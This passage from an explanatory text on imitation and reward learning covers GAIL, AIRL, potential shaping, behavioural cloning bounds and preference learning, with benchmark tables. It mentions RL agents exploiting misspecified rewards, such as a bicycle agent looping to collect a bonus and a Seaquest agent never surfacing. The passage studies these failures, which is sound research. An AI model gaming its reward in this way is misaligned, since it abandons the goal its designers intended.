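For the last step, Ho and Ermon use trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much the policy can change in one update. The learner does not have to solve a complete reinforcement learning problem each time the cost function changes. The overall scheme is modeled on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones.

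### Nine control tasks

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated tasks. Three are classic reinforcement learning problems, including the mountain car. In a fourth, Reacher, a jointed arm moves to a target. In the other five, a simulated body, such as the one-legged Hopper or the Humanoid, has to move forward. The demonstrations came from policies rather than people. Ho and Ermon had trained these expert policies with TRPO on each task's true reward, so they could score every imitator by the expert's actual goal.

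"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and with neural-network versions of Abbeel and Ng's feature matching and Syed and Schapire's game method. All the policies had the same architecture. Each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. The table gives average scores for the smallest and largest sets of demonstrations. On these tasks, a policy that acts at random scores between −282 and 123.

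| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | Feature matching | Game method | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 502 | 870 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Hopper | 25 | 3,384 | 3,331 | 3,459 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| Walker | 4 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| Walker | 25 | 1,599 | 4,368 | 4,688 | 6,832 | 6,717 |
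| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Ant | 25 | 3,236 | −5,122 | −3,271 | 4,133 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 5,192 | 5,146 | 10,362 | 9,575 |

GAIL closed at least 70% of the gap between random and expert performance in every row. With four demonstrations, cloning did worse than random on HalfCheetah and hardly better than random on Hopper and Walker. The two older methods hardly improved with more data, which suggests that the features limited their performance. On Ant, they did far worse than random.

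GAIL had less of an advantage on the other tasks. On Reacher with four demonstrations, cloning scored −11 and GAIL −67, compared with −43 for random actions and −4 for the expert. Cloning was still ahead with 18 demonstrations. On the three classic tasks, feature matching was ahead of GAIL in four of the twelve comparisons in Ho and Ermon's own figures, although they write that GAIL always beat the other methods there. The margins in those four were too small to mean much.

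For the five larger tasks, each average seems to come from 50 runs of a single trained policy, since Ho and Ermon mention repeated training only for the other four. That makes individual numbers unreliable. On Walker, cloning scored 5,947 with 11 demonstrations and 1,264 with 18, a drop that the extra seven almost certainly didn't cause. GAIL's lead on the Humanoid is much better supported than any single score, because it is large and holds for all three dataset sizes.

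GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of simulated interaction. Training took 1.5 million state–action pairs on each classic task, 10 million on Reacher, 25 million on each of the next four bodies and 75 million on the Humanoid. On Hopper with four demonstrations, GAIL used about 125,000 simulated pairs for every expert pair. Ho and Ermon say that TRPO needed a comparable amount to train the experts from the true reward, so GAIL takes roughly as much interaction as solving one reinforcement learning problem. An IRL loop of 30 rounds, like the one in the driving experiment, could take about 2 billion pairs on the Humanoid if each round started from scratch.

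### What produced the good scores?

GAIL has many parts besides the discriminator, and later researchers changed most of them. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) built one program with more than 50 adjustable design choices and used it to train over 500,000 agents. They used five of the same bodies and three tasks for a simulated five-fingered hand: opening a door, hammering a nail and turning a pen. Each agent had 11 demonstrations.

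One of their results affects how we should read the scores above. GAIL's cost, log D, is always negative, so the learner gets a positive reward for every extra step, however poor the imitation. Even when D is 0.5 everywhere, that reward is 0.69 per step. On Hopper, Walker, Ant and the Humanoid, a run ends early if the body falls over, so the learner has a reason to stay upright whatever the expert did, and staying upright is most of the task.

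Researchers can remove this bias by adding an "absorbing state", an imaginary state that a run enters when it ends and then never leaves, so that the discriminator also compares how long the expert and the learner spend there. GAIL's reward did much better than the alternatives on tasks where runs can end early, but this advantage disappeared when the absorbing state was added. Orsini and colleagues conclude that the bias drives much of the learning when there is no absorbing state. The bias can't explain all of GAIL's success, since HalfCheetah has no early endings and GAIL matched the expert there from four demonstrations. But on the other bodies, part of what looked like imitation may have come from the sign of the logarithm in GAIL's reward, which happened to favour what the designer wanted.

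Orsini and colleagues also tested Ho and Ermon's suggestion that starting from a cloned policy would save a lot of practice. It saved very little, because the untrained discriminator gave the cloned policy meaningless feedback and the policy usually deteriorated quickly. Reinforcement learning methods that reuse old experience did reduce the practice needed. Rescaling the observations often mattered more than the choice of reward formula or learning algorithm, but it helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

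Orsini and colleagues ranked their settings by the true reward, which they had because the tasks were benchmarks. An engineer who uses imitation because nobody can write the reward down has no such score for choosing settings.

### Human demonstrators

For the door and hammer tasks, Orsini and colleagues had demonstrations from a person as well as from a trained policy. The reward formula from AIRL, a later adversarial method, worked best with the policy's demonstrations, but GAIL's own formula worked better with the person's. Showing the discriminator the expert's actions as well as the states usually helped when the expert was a trained policy and hurt when it was a person. Smaller discriminators and stronger regularization also worked better with human data, probably because a large network can overfit to a person's quirks.

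People pause to think, for example, so in some positions the most common action in the recordings, by far, is to do nothing. The people could also stop when they considered the job done, while the learner had to continue for exactly 200 steps, so it couldn't match the states they visited however well it opened the door. GAIL's formula may have worked better because the Jensen–Shannon divergence has an upper limit. A mismatch the learner can't avoid then adds only a bounded penalty, whereas under the measure behind AIRL's formula, a single visit to a state the expert never enters can in theory add an infinite one.

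When a person pauses during a demonstration, the pause counts towards their occupancy measure even though it isn't part of their goal. A method that matches state visits is therefore trained to copy pauses along with purposeful movement. Demonstrations from trained policies hide this problem because such policies don't hesitate. The benchmark's reward also differs slightly from the person's goal, since it is highest when the door is fully open and some people stopped a little before that. Orsini and colleagues caution that two tasks are too few for general conclusions, but they are enough to show that results with artificial experts may not carry over to people.

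### When is copying enough?

Cloning's weak results in 2016 were partly due to the data. Orsini and colleagues, following earlier work, kept only every 20th state–action pair of each demonstration to make the tasks harder, and Ho and Ermon's demonstrations were similarly short, at about 50 pairs. Ho and Ermon also set aside 30% of the pairs for validation, so from four demonstrations the clone learned from about 140. Thinning the data probably hurts cloning more than GAIL, because a few scattered samples still show which states an expert visits but leave long gaps in the record of what the expert does there.

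*Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019) introduced ValueDICE, a method for matching visits, and reported that cloning usually failed with one of Ho and Ermon's expert trajectories but recovered the expert's performance with ten. In *Rethinking ValueDice*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) found that with complete demonstrations, cloning with weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, came close to the expert and did about as well as ValueDICE. When they thinned the demonstrations, ValueDICE stopped working. Some of the advantage credited to matching visits therefore came from comparing it with a poorly regularized clone.

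One way to improve on the T²ε bound is to question the expert during training. Ross and colleagues' DAgger algorithm runs the learner, asks the expert what they would have done in the situations it reached, adds the answers to the data and trains again. The learner's extra loss then grows with uTε, where u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover from a slip in a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows in proportion to T, but if a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T and the bound is no better than before. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can question the expert.

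In 2024, Foster and co-authors argued that cloning may need no such help. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) summarizes their finding that a longer task may not make imitation any worse if the learner minimizes the log loss. The log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the expert's action. Its sum over a run measures the probability that the learner gave to the expert's whole sequence of choices, so a learner with a low total imitates entire runs well.

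This is compatible with the older bound, which holds ε fixed as the task gets longer. A run that is twice as long also contains twice as many examples. Suppose this halves the cloned driver's error rate, from one step in 1,000 to one in 2,000. On the 200-step trip it now does the wrong thing for about 9.7 steps, or 4.9% of the trip, the same share as on the shorter one. The argument works only if the extra examples are informative about the decisions the driver will face, as they are when the same driving rule applies throughout.

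Foster and co-authors' result suits text or board games, where actions come from a list and a learner can hope to match the expert's choice exactly. It suits the simulated bodies less well. If an expert always applies a force of exactly 0.3172, a learner that predicts 0.3171 is wrong every time, although the error is tiny. Such a learner never gets close to the expert by the strict measures that the proof needs.

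Simchowitz and colleagues prove that with continuous actions, a learner's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in stable systems, where a disturbance would die away if nobody touched the controls. Their proof uses two systems that look the same in the demonstrations. Each has an expert who keeps it steady, but one expert's corrections would destabilize the other system, and a learner that imitates well has to risk making the wrong corrections. In a simulation of one such system, ordinary cloning had larger errors than a controller that did nothing.

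The result covers any method that learns a smooth and fairly simple policy from recordings alone, including IRL without practice in the environment. GAIL escapes it because its learner practises and so finds out which corrections work. A policy can also avoid the problem with less effort by committing to several actions at a time (action chunking) or by drawing its actions from a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a plausible action. Both did better than ordinary cloning in the simulation. Cloning also works if the expert's demonstrations are varied enough to show how to recover from small deviations. But if the system is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

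Whether cloning is enough depends on the task. With complete demonstrations and a well-regularized network, it does much better than it did in the 2016 experiments. The case for letting the learner practise, as GAIL does, is strongest in continuous control when there are few demonstrations and they all follow the same narrow path.

### Walking robots and self-driving cars

Roboticists still use adversarial imitation, but often for the narrower purpose of making robots move naturally. In an adversarial motion prior (AMP), a discriminator compares a robot's movements with recordings of people or animals, and its output becomes a reward. *RuN* (2025) traces the idea from animated characters to real humanoid robots. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) applies it to humanoids designed primarily for appearance, and explains that reinforcement learning without such recordings tends to need extensive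 reward tuning and often produces unnatural movement.

*DAMP* (2026), a system for humanoid walking, adds the discriminator's reward to a separate task reward. Engineers specify the robot's goal, and the demonstrations show only how it should move. This suits a method that matches behaviour without recovering a goal. *ADP* (2026) has the discriminator compare features of the robot's dynamics instead of joint positions and speeds, because a robot that has just been pushed needs to keep its dynamics close to those of good walking more than it needs to hold the right pose.

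Other work replaces the discriminator. *RuN* uses a generative model that learns human motion beforehand, stays fixed during training and gives the robot a specific movement to follow. It credits this approach with more natural and more stable movement. *HuMBLE* (2026) argues that adversarial and generative methods have unstable training, indirect control over behaviour or too much computation on the robot. It trains a policy with full reference motions and then distils it into one that can do without them. *HuMBLE* proposes a rival method, so its criticism isn't neutral, but *DAMP* also has to add a penalty term to keep its adversarial training stable.

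Plain imitation, or cloning, still dominates self-driving research. *DriveMLP* (2026) attributes this to how easily it scales to large collections of human driving. But the learner still encounters different situations from the expert, which *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) calls a fundamental limitation of cloning. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) (CARLA is a driving simulator) warns that a low error on recorded data is necessary for good driving but doesn't show that a model drives well.

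The usual response is to let the learner drive during training and see the results of its own actions, as GAIL's learner does, but this no longer requires an adversary. *DriveMLP* lists methods that match visits without a discriminator, and others that calculate a reward directly from the demonstrations. Its own planner is a small network trained with standard reinforcement learning in a simulator that replays recorded traffic. The paper reports that this planner is much more robust to disturbed actions than leading imitation methods and uses data better. The other cars in the simulator follow their recorded paths whatever the planner does, so the test can't show how it would cope with drivers who react to it.

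## Carrying a learned reward into a changed environment

If an engineer disables two legs of a simulated robot that GAIL has taught to walk, the robot needs a new gait, but GAIL provides no suitable reward for learning one. Its policy suits the old body, and its finished discriminator is unsuitable as a reward. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which changes the discriminator so that training produces a usable reward. They tested AIRL's rewards in environments where the expert's old behaviour no longer worked.

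### Potential shaping

AIRL deals with one particular way in which different rewards can produce the same behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged. Their answer starts with any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. A programmer can then add

$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

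to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run, these additions cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) after discounting, and so on. If the run never ends, or if the potential is zero where it ends, only −Φ(s₀) is left. Every policy that starts in s₀ loses the same amount, so the best one is still the best.

Programmers use this "potential shaping" to give a learner hints, for example by setting a higher potential on squares nearer the door. Other hints can teach the wrong behaviour. In the 1990s, a program that got a bonus for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus for ever. With a potential, the reward it gained on one part of the loop would have been lost on the part that led away from the goal, apart from discounting. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known bugs of this kind to bonuses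 that don't come from a potential. They also prove that potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number are the only changes that are safe in every task. In a single task, other changes can be harmless too, such as raising the rug penalty from 2 to 3. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterizes the full set of harmless changes.

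An observer who sees only the best behaviour can't tell the true reward from a shaped one, but this does no harm as long as the environment stays the same. Suppose the action "right" leads from a start state to a goal worth 1, "left" leads to an empty room worth 0, and the run ends in either place. With γ = 0.9, the best achievable value is 0.9 at the start, 1 at the goal and 0 in the empty room. Using these values as the potential gives a shaped reward of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 for "right" and 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 for "left". The reward at the goal becomes 1 − 1 = 0.

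A learner that stores 0 for "right" and −0.9 for "left" behaves perfectly, but if someone swaps the two destinations, it still goes right and ends up in the empty room. A learner that stored a reward of 1 for reaching the goal can plan again and go left.

The reward fails after the swap because the learner stored the shaping formula's results by action, which built the old destinations into the reward. Recalculating the formula from the state actually reached would have avoided this. Fu and colleagues therefore let the learned reward depend only on the current state. They also claim that no other kind of reward can give the right policy under all dynamics (that is, all transition probabilities). This is true of rewards attached to actions, but too strong for rewards that may depend on the next state, since the 1999 theorem covers the recalculated version.

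### How AIRL separates the reward from the shaping

AIRL alternates between a discriminator and a policy, as GAIL does, but its discriminator has a fixed form:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s') + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here D is the estimated probability that a step came from the expert, the reverse of GAIL's convention. The program can compute π(a|s), the current policy's probability of taking the action, so the discriminator only has to learn f. The policy's reward for each step is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s). The policy therefore maximizes f plus its entropy.

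When the policy matches the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere, as in GAIL. But exp f must then equal π(a|s), so f is the logarithm of the expert's action probability and still distinguishes good actions from bad. In the example, a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1 goes right 71% of the time, so f is about −0.34 for "right" and −1.24 for "left". The difference is 0.9, the same as the difference between the two numbers that failed after the swap.

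To remove the shaping, Fu and colleagues divide f into two parts, each with its own adjustable function:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The function g is the reward and h acts as a potential. In the example, g can be 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, while h is 1 at the goal, 0 in the empty room and 1.24 at the start. For "right", this gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 1.24 = −0.34, as required. After training, the engineer discards h and uses g to train a new policy in the changed environment.

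The discriminator's form comes from *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016). An energy-based model assigns every possible object a number called its energy and a probability proportional to exp(−energy). Maximum entropy IRL is a model of this kind in which the objects are whole runs and the energy is a run's total cost. The normalizing constant Z is hard to compute because it is a sum over all possible runs. Finn and colleagues consider a generative adversarial network for which the program can calculate q(τ), the generator's probability of producing a run τ. They give the discriminator the form above, with exp(−cost)/Z in place of exp f and q(τ) in place of π(a|s). They prove that training this discriminator fits the cost just as maximum entropy IRL does and also estimates Z. The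 generator's loss is its average cost minus its entropy, so the generator serves as the policy. AIRL applies the same idea to single steps, because estimates based on whole runs vary too much.

Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward and h equals the true value function, each plus a constant, if four conditions hold. The true reward must depend only on the state, an action taken in a given state must always lead to the same next state, and training must reach the ideal f. The fourth condition is that the dynamics are "decomposable". Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and the dynamics are decomposable if a chain of such links connects any two states.

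A room with a floor coloured like a chessboard can fail this last condition if the person walks forever and must step to a neighbouring square each time. Every step changes the colour of the square, so no chain links the two colours. Suppose we add 1 to the reward of every light square and subtract 0.9 from every dark one. With γ = 0.9, a dark square followed by a light one adds −0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0, so all walks from the same square gain the same amount and the best policy doesn't change. The new reward depends only on the state and fits the behaviour perfectly, but it is wrong. A machine that is later allowed to stand still can stop on a light square and collect the extra 1 at every step. Letting the person stand still during the demonstrations would have linked the colours, and Fu and colleagues give this as one way to meet the condition.

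### The altered maze and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on randomly generated tasks with 16 states and four actions, in which only one state carried a reward. AIRL recovered this reward when g could depend only on the state. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL found a shaped reward instead. They then changed the transition probabilities and trained new policies on both rewards. The state-only reward produced an optimal policy, but the shaped reward produced one that did only slightly better than acting at random.

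They then ran tests on two continuous tasks. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a maze, and after training they moved the wall so that the way round it was on the right instead of the left. In the other, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and they then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The experts were policies trained on the true reward. The table gives average scores over five runs in the changed environments, from *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. GAN-GCL is the whole-run method of Finn and colleagues.

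| Method | Altered maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward may depend on action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, reward may depend on action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL, old policy reused | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, training on the state-only reward worked almost as well as training on the true one. The ant learned to turn and crawl forwards on its hind legs, a gait that was not in any demonstration, so AIRL had learned more than the expert's movements. But the ant scored only 41% as high as one trained on the true reward.

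The most informative comparison is between the two AIRL rows, because they differ only in what g may depend on. The GAIL row instead shows how badly a copied policy can fail, because Fu and colleagues moved GAIL's finished policy into the new environment without training a new one on its discriminator.

Restricting the reward to states can reduce performance when the environment doesn't change. With 50 demonstrations on HalfCheetah, AIRL scored only 892 with a state-only reward, compared with 1,840 when the reward could also depend on actions, which was about the same as the expert's 1,811. A state-only reward also can't represent preferences about the actions themselves, such as a passenger's dislike of sharp braking.

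In Fu and colleagues' method, the discriminator learns to distinguish the expert from the current policy, so the learned reward may stop penalizing mistakes that the policy no longer makes. A new policy that starts from scratch will make those mistakes again. To reduce this problem, Fu and colleagues also trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds.

### Disputes about when the reward transfers

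Several later papers reported that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly, and others called its decomposability condition too idealized. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list these criticisms and defend the method. They blame much of the poor transfer on soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that other researchers had substituted for the original one because it needs less practice. SAC maximizes reward plus α times entropy. Zhang and colleagues derive that AIRL with SAC recovers the true reward plus shaping plus a further term:

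$$\gamma\alpha\, E\big[\log \pi(a' \mid s')\big]$$

This term depends on how the expert acts in the next state, and therefore on the old dynamics. They recommend learning the reward with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which maximizes plain reward, and training the new policy with SAC.

The extra term appears because, in their derivation, the expert maximizes reward alone while the learner maximizes reward plus entropy. In Fu and colleagues' proof, both maximize reward plus entropy, and the term cancels. The result therefore shows how a wrong assumption about the expert's objective can end up in the learned reward, not that SAC is unsuitable in general.

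Zhang and colleagues also propose replacing decomposability with the condition that P − I has rank |S| − 1, where P is the matrix of probabilities of moving between states under the best policy and |S| is the number of states. To show that the old condition is too weak, they describe a task with three states, two of which are traps. The middle state leads to all three with equal probability, so all the states are linked, but the rank is 1 instead of 2. The objection holds if the move from the middle state is left to chance, since a person who never chooses anything can't reveal a reward. If the person chooses where to go, comparing the actions that lead to each state rules out the unwanted shaping.

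The new condition is also insufficient, as the chessboard room shows. If one square holds a prize, the best policy from anywhere is to go there and then step back and forth between that square and a neighbour. This gives P − I the required rank, but the reward that favours light squares still fits the behaviour. The proof wrongly assumes that the learned reward has no error. It sets b to zero in the equation (γP − I)f = b, where f is the potential and b is that error, and so concludes that f is constant.

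In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) argue that the rank condition almost always holds when there are many states. They treat P as a random table, with all tables equally likely, and prove that P − I then has the required rank with high probability. They conclude that AIRL's design is sound and that poor transfer comes from unstable training. But in a random table any state can lead to any other in one step, while a walker or a robot can reach only nearby states. And if the rank condition isn't sufficient, showing that it usually holds can't settle the question. They also report experiments in which using PPO first and SAC afterwards improves transfer considerably, a finding that doesn't depend on the rank argument.

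*Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, addresses the forgetting problem. In adversarial training, the policy takes only a few steps towards each new reward, so the final reward can guide improvements to the current policy but may be useless for training another. The paper's method, TRIRL, also makes small policy updates, but after each one it adjusts the reward so that the updated policy is optimal for it. In a point maze, AIRL's own policy scored 0.45 on a scale where TRIRL's scored about 1. A new policy trained on AIRL's final reward scored 0.35 in the same maze and 0.06 in a changed one, while one trained on TRIRL's reward scored 0.98 and 0.96. On a disabled ant, the scores were 0.42 for AIRL and 0.89 for TRIRL. TRIRL's developers ran the comparison, and their version of AIRL did badly even in the unchanged maze.

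### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

AIRL addresses the ambiguity by restricting the reward. Another approach is to watch the expert in several environments, as Amin and Singh did with mazes. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner also chooses the environments. This makes sense when the environment is easy to change but demonstrations are hard to collect, as when a laboratory can easily vary the weight of an object but needs a skilled operator for every recording.

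Their algorithm first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. Then it repeatedly picks the environment where the expert's behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They prove that, after the first phase, the learner's loss on the true reward shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. In a new environment, the learner may have an additional loss that no number of demonstrations can remove, if behaviour there depends on something that can't be learned from any of the training environments.

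They tested this on random tasks with 20 states and five actions. Each learner trained on ten environments and 100 demonstrations. The table shows the worst loss over 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100 (lower is better). In one set of training environments, the environments differed from each other about equally, while in the other some were similar and some very different.

| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
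|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Cycling first, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier method for choosing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One policy made robust to many environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

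IRL in a single environment did worse than copying. The rewards in this test could depend on actions, so they lacked AIRL's protection, but the result shows that inferring a reward does not by itself make a machine adaptable. GAIL did worst of all when Villin and colleagues trained new policies on its learned reward, a test missing from the 2017 comparison. When the environments differed evenly, most of the improvement came from using several of them, and actively choosing among them added little. When they differed unevenly, active choice reduced the loss by about a third compared with cycling through them.

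Another method, *ConTraIRL* (2026), varies the goal as well as the dynamics and tests the learned reward on new combinations of the two. The learner sees some of the expert's states in each new combination, typically a fifth of those from one run, so the test is easier than one that provides only earlier demonstrations.

Villin and colleagues also used sets of 100 random mazes with three goals of different value. Active choice from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling did with 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert wanders at random in such a maze, and the learner infers that all reachable squares are worth the same. This inference works because the expert follows the Boltzmann-rational model exactly and the learner knows β. A real person who couldn't reach any goal might stop moving, and the learner could wrongly conclude that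 the person likes that square.

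## Learning from comparisons in Atari games and simulated robots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to control simulated robots and play Atari video games, using people's comparisons of short clips and no demonstrations. One of the robots, the Hopper, is little more than a single jointed leg. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip with it, because that would mean choosing the force at every joint many times a second, but almost anyone can watch two clips and say which looks more like a backflip. Earlier researchers had also learned from comparisons, but on much simpler tasks and often with features they had chosen by hand.

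### The training loop

The method runs three processes at the same time:

1. A policy acts in the simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves it, using the reward model's predictions as the reward.
2. The program cuts pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, from the policy's behaviour. A person picks the better clip, declares a tie or says that they can't compare the two.
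3. The program retrains the reward model on the comparisons collected so far, leaving out the pairs that the person couldn't compare.

As the policy changes, the person sees new kinds of behaviour, and their answers correct the reward model where it has become inaccurate.

The reward model, r̂, gives a number to each step of a clip. To fit it, Christiano and colleagues assume that people choose between two clips, σ¹ and σ², according to a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

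$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

This is the Boltzmann-rational formula with two options and β = 1. If the reward model predicts a total of 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second, the formula gives the first clip a 73% chance of being the person's choice. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer:

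$$\text{loss} = -\log \hat P(\sigma^{+} \succ \sigma^{-})$$

Here σ⁺ is the clip that the person chose and σ⁻ is the other one. A tie counts as half a choice of each clip. In the example, the loss is about 0.31 if the person chooses the first clip and 1.31 if they choose the second. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss, which raises the predicted reward of clips that people prefer. The loss depends only on differences between totals, so the program rescales the predictions before it uses them to train the policy.

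People sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues allow for this by assuming that 10% of answers are random. The predicted probability that either clip is preferred then never exceeds 95%, so a single careless answer adds at most about 3 to the loss.

### Eight robots, seven games and a backflip

The main tests used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each had a known reward, which Christiano and colleagues hid from the learner and used only for scoring. Runs in these tasks normally end when the robot falls over or the player dies. This gives a clue to the goal that a learner can benefit from without any feedback, as GAIL probably did. Christiano and colleagues removed the clue by making all runs the same length, so that the comparisons were the learner's only guidance.

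Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm made most of the comparisons. They took three to five seconds per comparison, or between 30 minutes and five hours per task. With 700 human comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward, they did slightly better, perhaps because the reward model also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to reward.

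The games needed 5,500 human comparisons each, and the results were less even. In Beamrider and Pong, training on comparisons made by the program matched or came close to training on the real score. In Breakout and Space Invaders it never came close, though the learner improved a lot. In Q\*bert, the learner trained on human comparisons failed to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, training on human comparisons worked better than training on the real score. The game gives points for passing cars, which a beginner hardly ever does by accident, but the contractors rewarded any progress towards passing one.

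The contractors worked from written instructions. For the Hopper, they were to judge clips first by movement to the right, using height as a tiebreaker. So the tests show that people can convey a goal that someone has already put into words, and that describing what to look for in a clip is much easier than writing a formula about joint angles. The results with human feedback also come from a single run per task.

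The backflip is a better example of a goal without a ready-made reward. Christiano and colleagues judged 900 pairs of clips themselves, in less than an hour, and the Hopper learned to flip, land upright and repeat. They also used 800 comparisons to teach another robot to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach a car in Enduro to keep level with other cars. No score exists for these behaviours, so the evidence of success is that people who watch the videos see the intended behaviour.

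People find it easier to compare clips than to score them consistently. Even when Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on each clip's exact total reward, the simulated robots learned much less well than they did from comparisons, probably because the totals varied so widely in size. In the Atari games, neither kind of data was consistently better.

### Demonstrations and comparisons on the same nine games

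A comparison helps only if the two clips differ in a way that matters. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player must make a long series of correct moves to earn any points, so a beginner's clips all look equally bad. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) addresses this by adding demonstrations from an expert game tester. The learner first imitates the demonstrations. It then improves through the same loop of comparisons and reinforcement learning, while a penalty keeps pushing it towards the expert's actions in situations the expert met.

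In one version, the program also generated comparisons automatically by pairing clips of the learner's early play with clips from the demonstrations and marking the demonstration as better. This trained the reward model much as GAIL trains its discriminator.

The table shows average scores after 50 million steps with 6,800 comparisons, all of which a program made from the true score. The "both" column includes the automatic comparisons. The last column is for a learner that had the demonstrations and received the true score at every step.

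| Game | Demonstrator | Comparisons alone | Both | Demonstrations and true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | no gain from more labels | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
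| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Imitation alone did badly in most games. Adding comparisons improved performance in every game except Private Eye, where it made performance much worse unless the program also used automatic comparisons. Demonstrations helped most in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert. They hurt in Enduro because the expert was not very good at the game and training kept pulling the program back towards the expert's actions.

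The combined method beat the demonstrator's average in only three games. The reward model doesn't explain all of the shortfall, because in five of the other six games the learner with the true score also fell short. The exception was Seaquest, where the player controls a submarine that has to surface for air. The learner never learned that it had to, because Ibarz and colleagues had replaced the end of the game with a small penalty, and it could more than make up for this by staying down and shooting. The comparisons also failed to convey how many more points the game gives for rescuing divers than for shooting. A clip worth 10 points beats one worth 9 in the same way as a clip worth 100 does, so the model can learn the size of a reward only from a chain of comparisons with rewards in between.

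Demonstrations took much less human time than comparisons. At 15 frames a second, the expert's recordings last about 12 to 84 minutes per game, while 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours at the rate of 750 an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume. Using demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

### When people tried to help

Ibarz and colleagues also ran the combined method with human annotators. People did better than the program only in Beamrider, and did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. They gave wrong answers 5–10% of the time, which mattered in Montezuma's Revenge but had little effect in most games.

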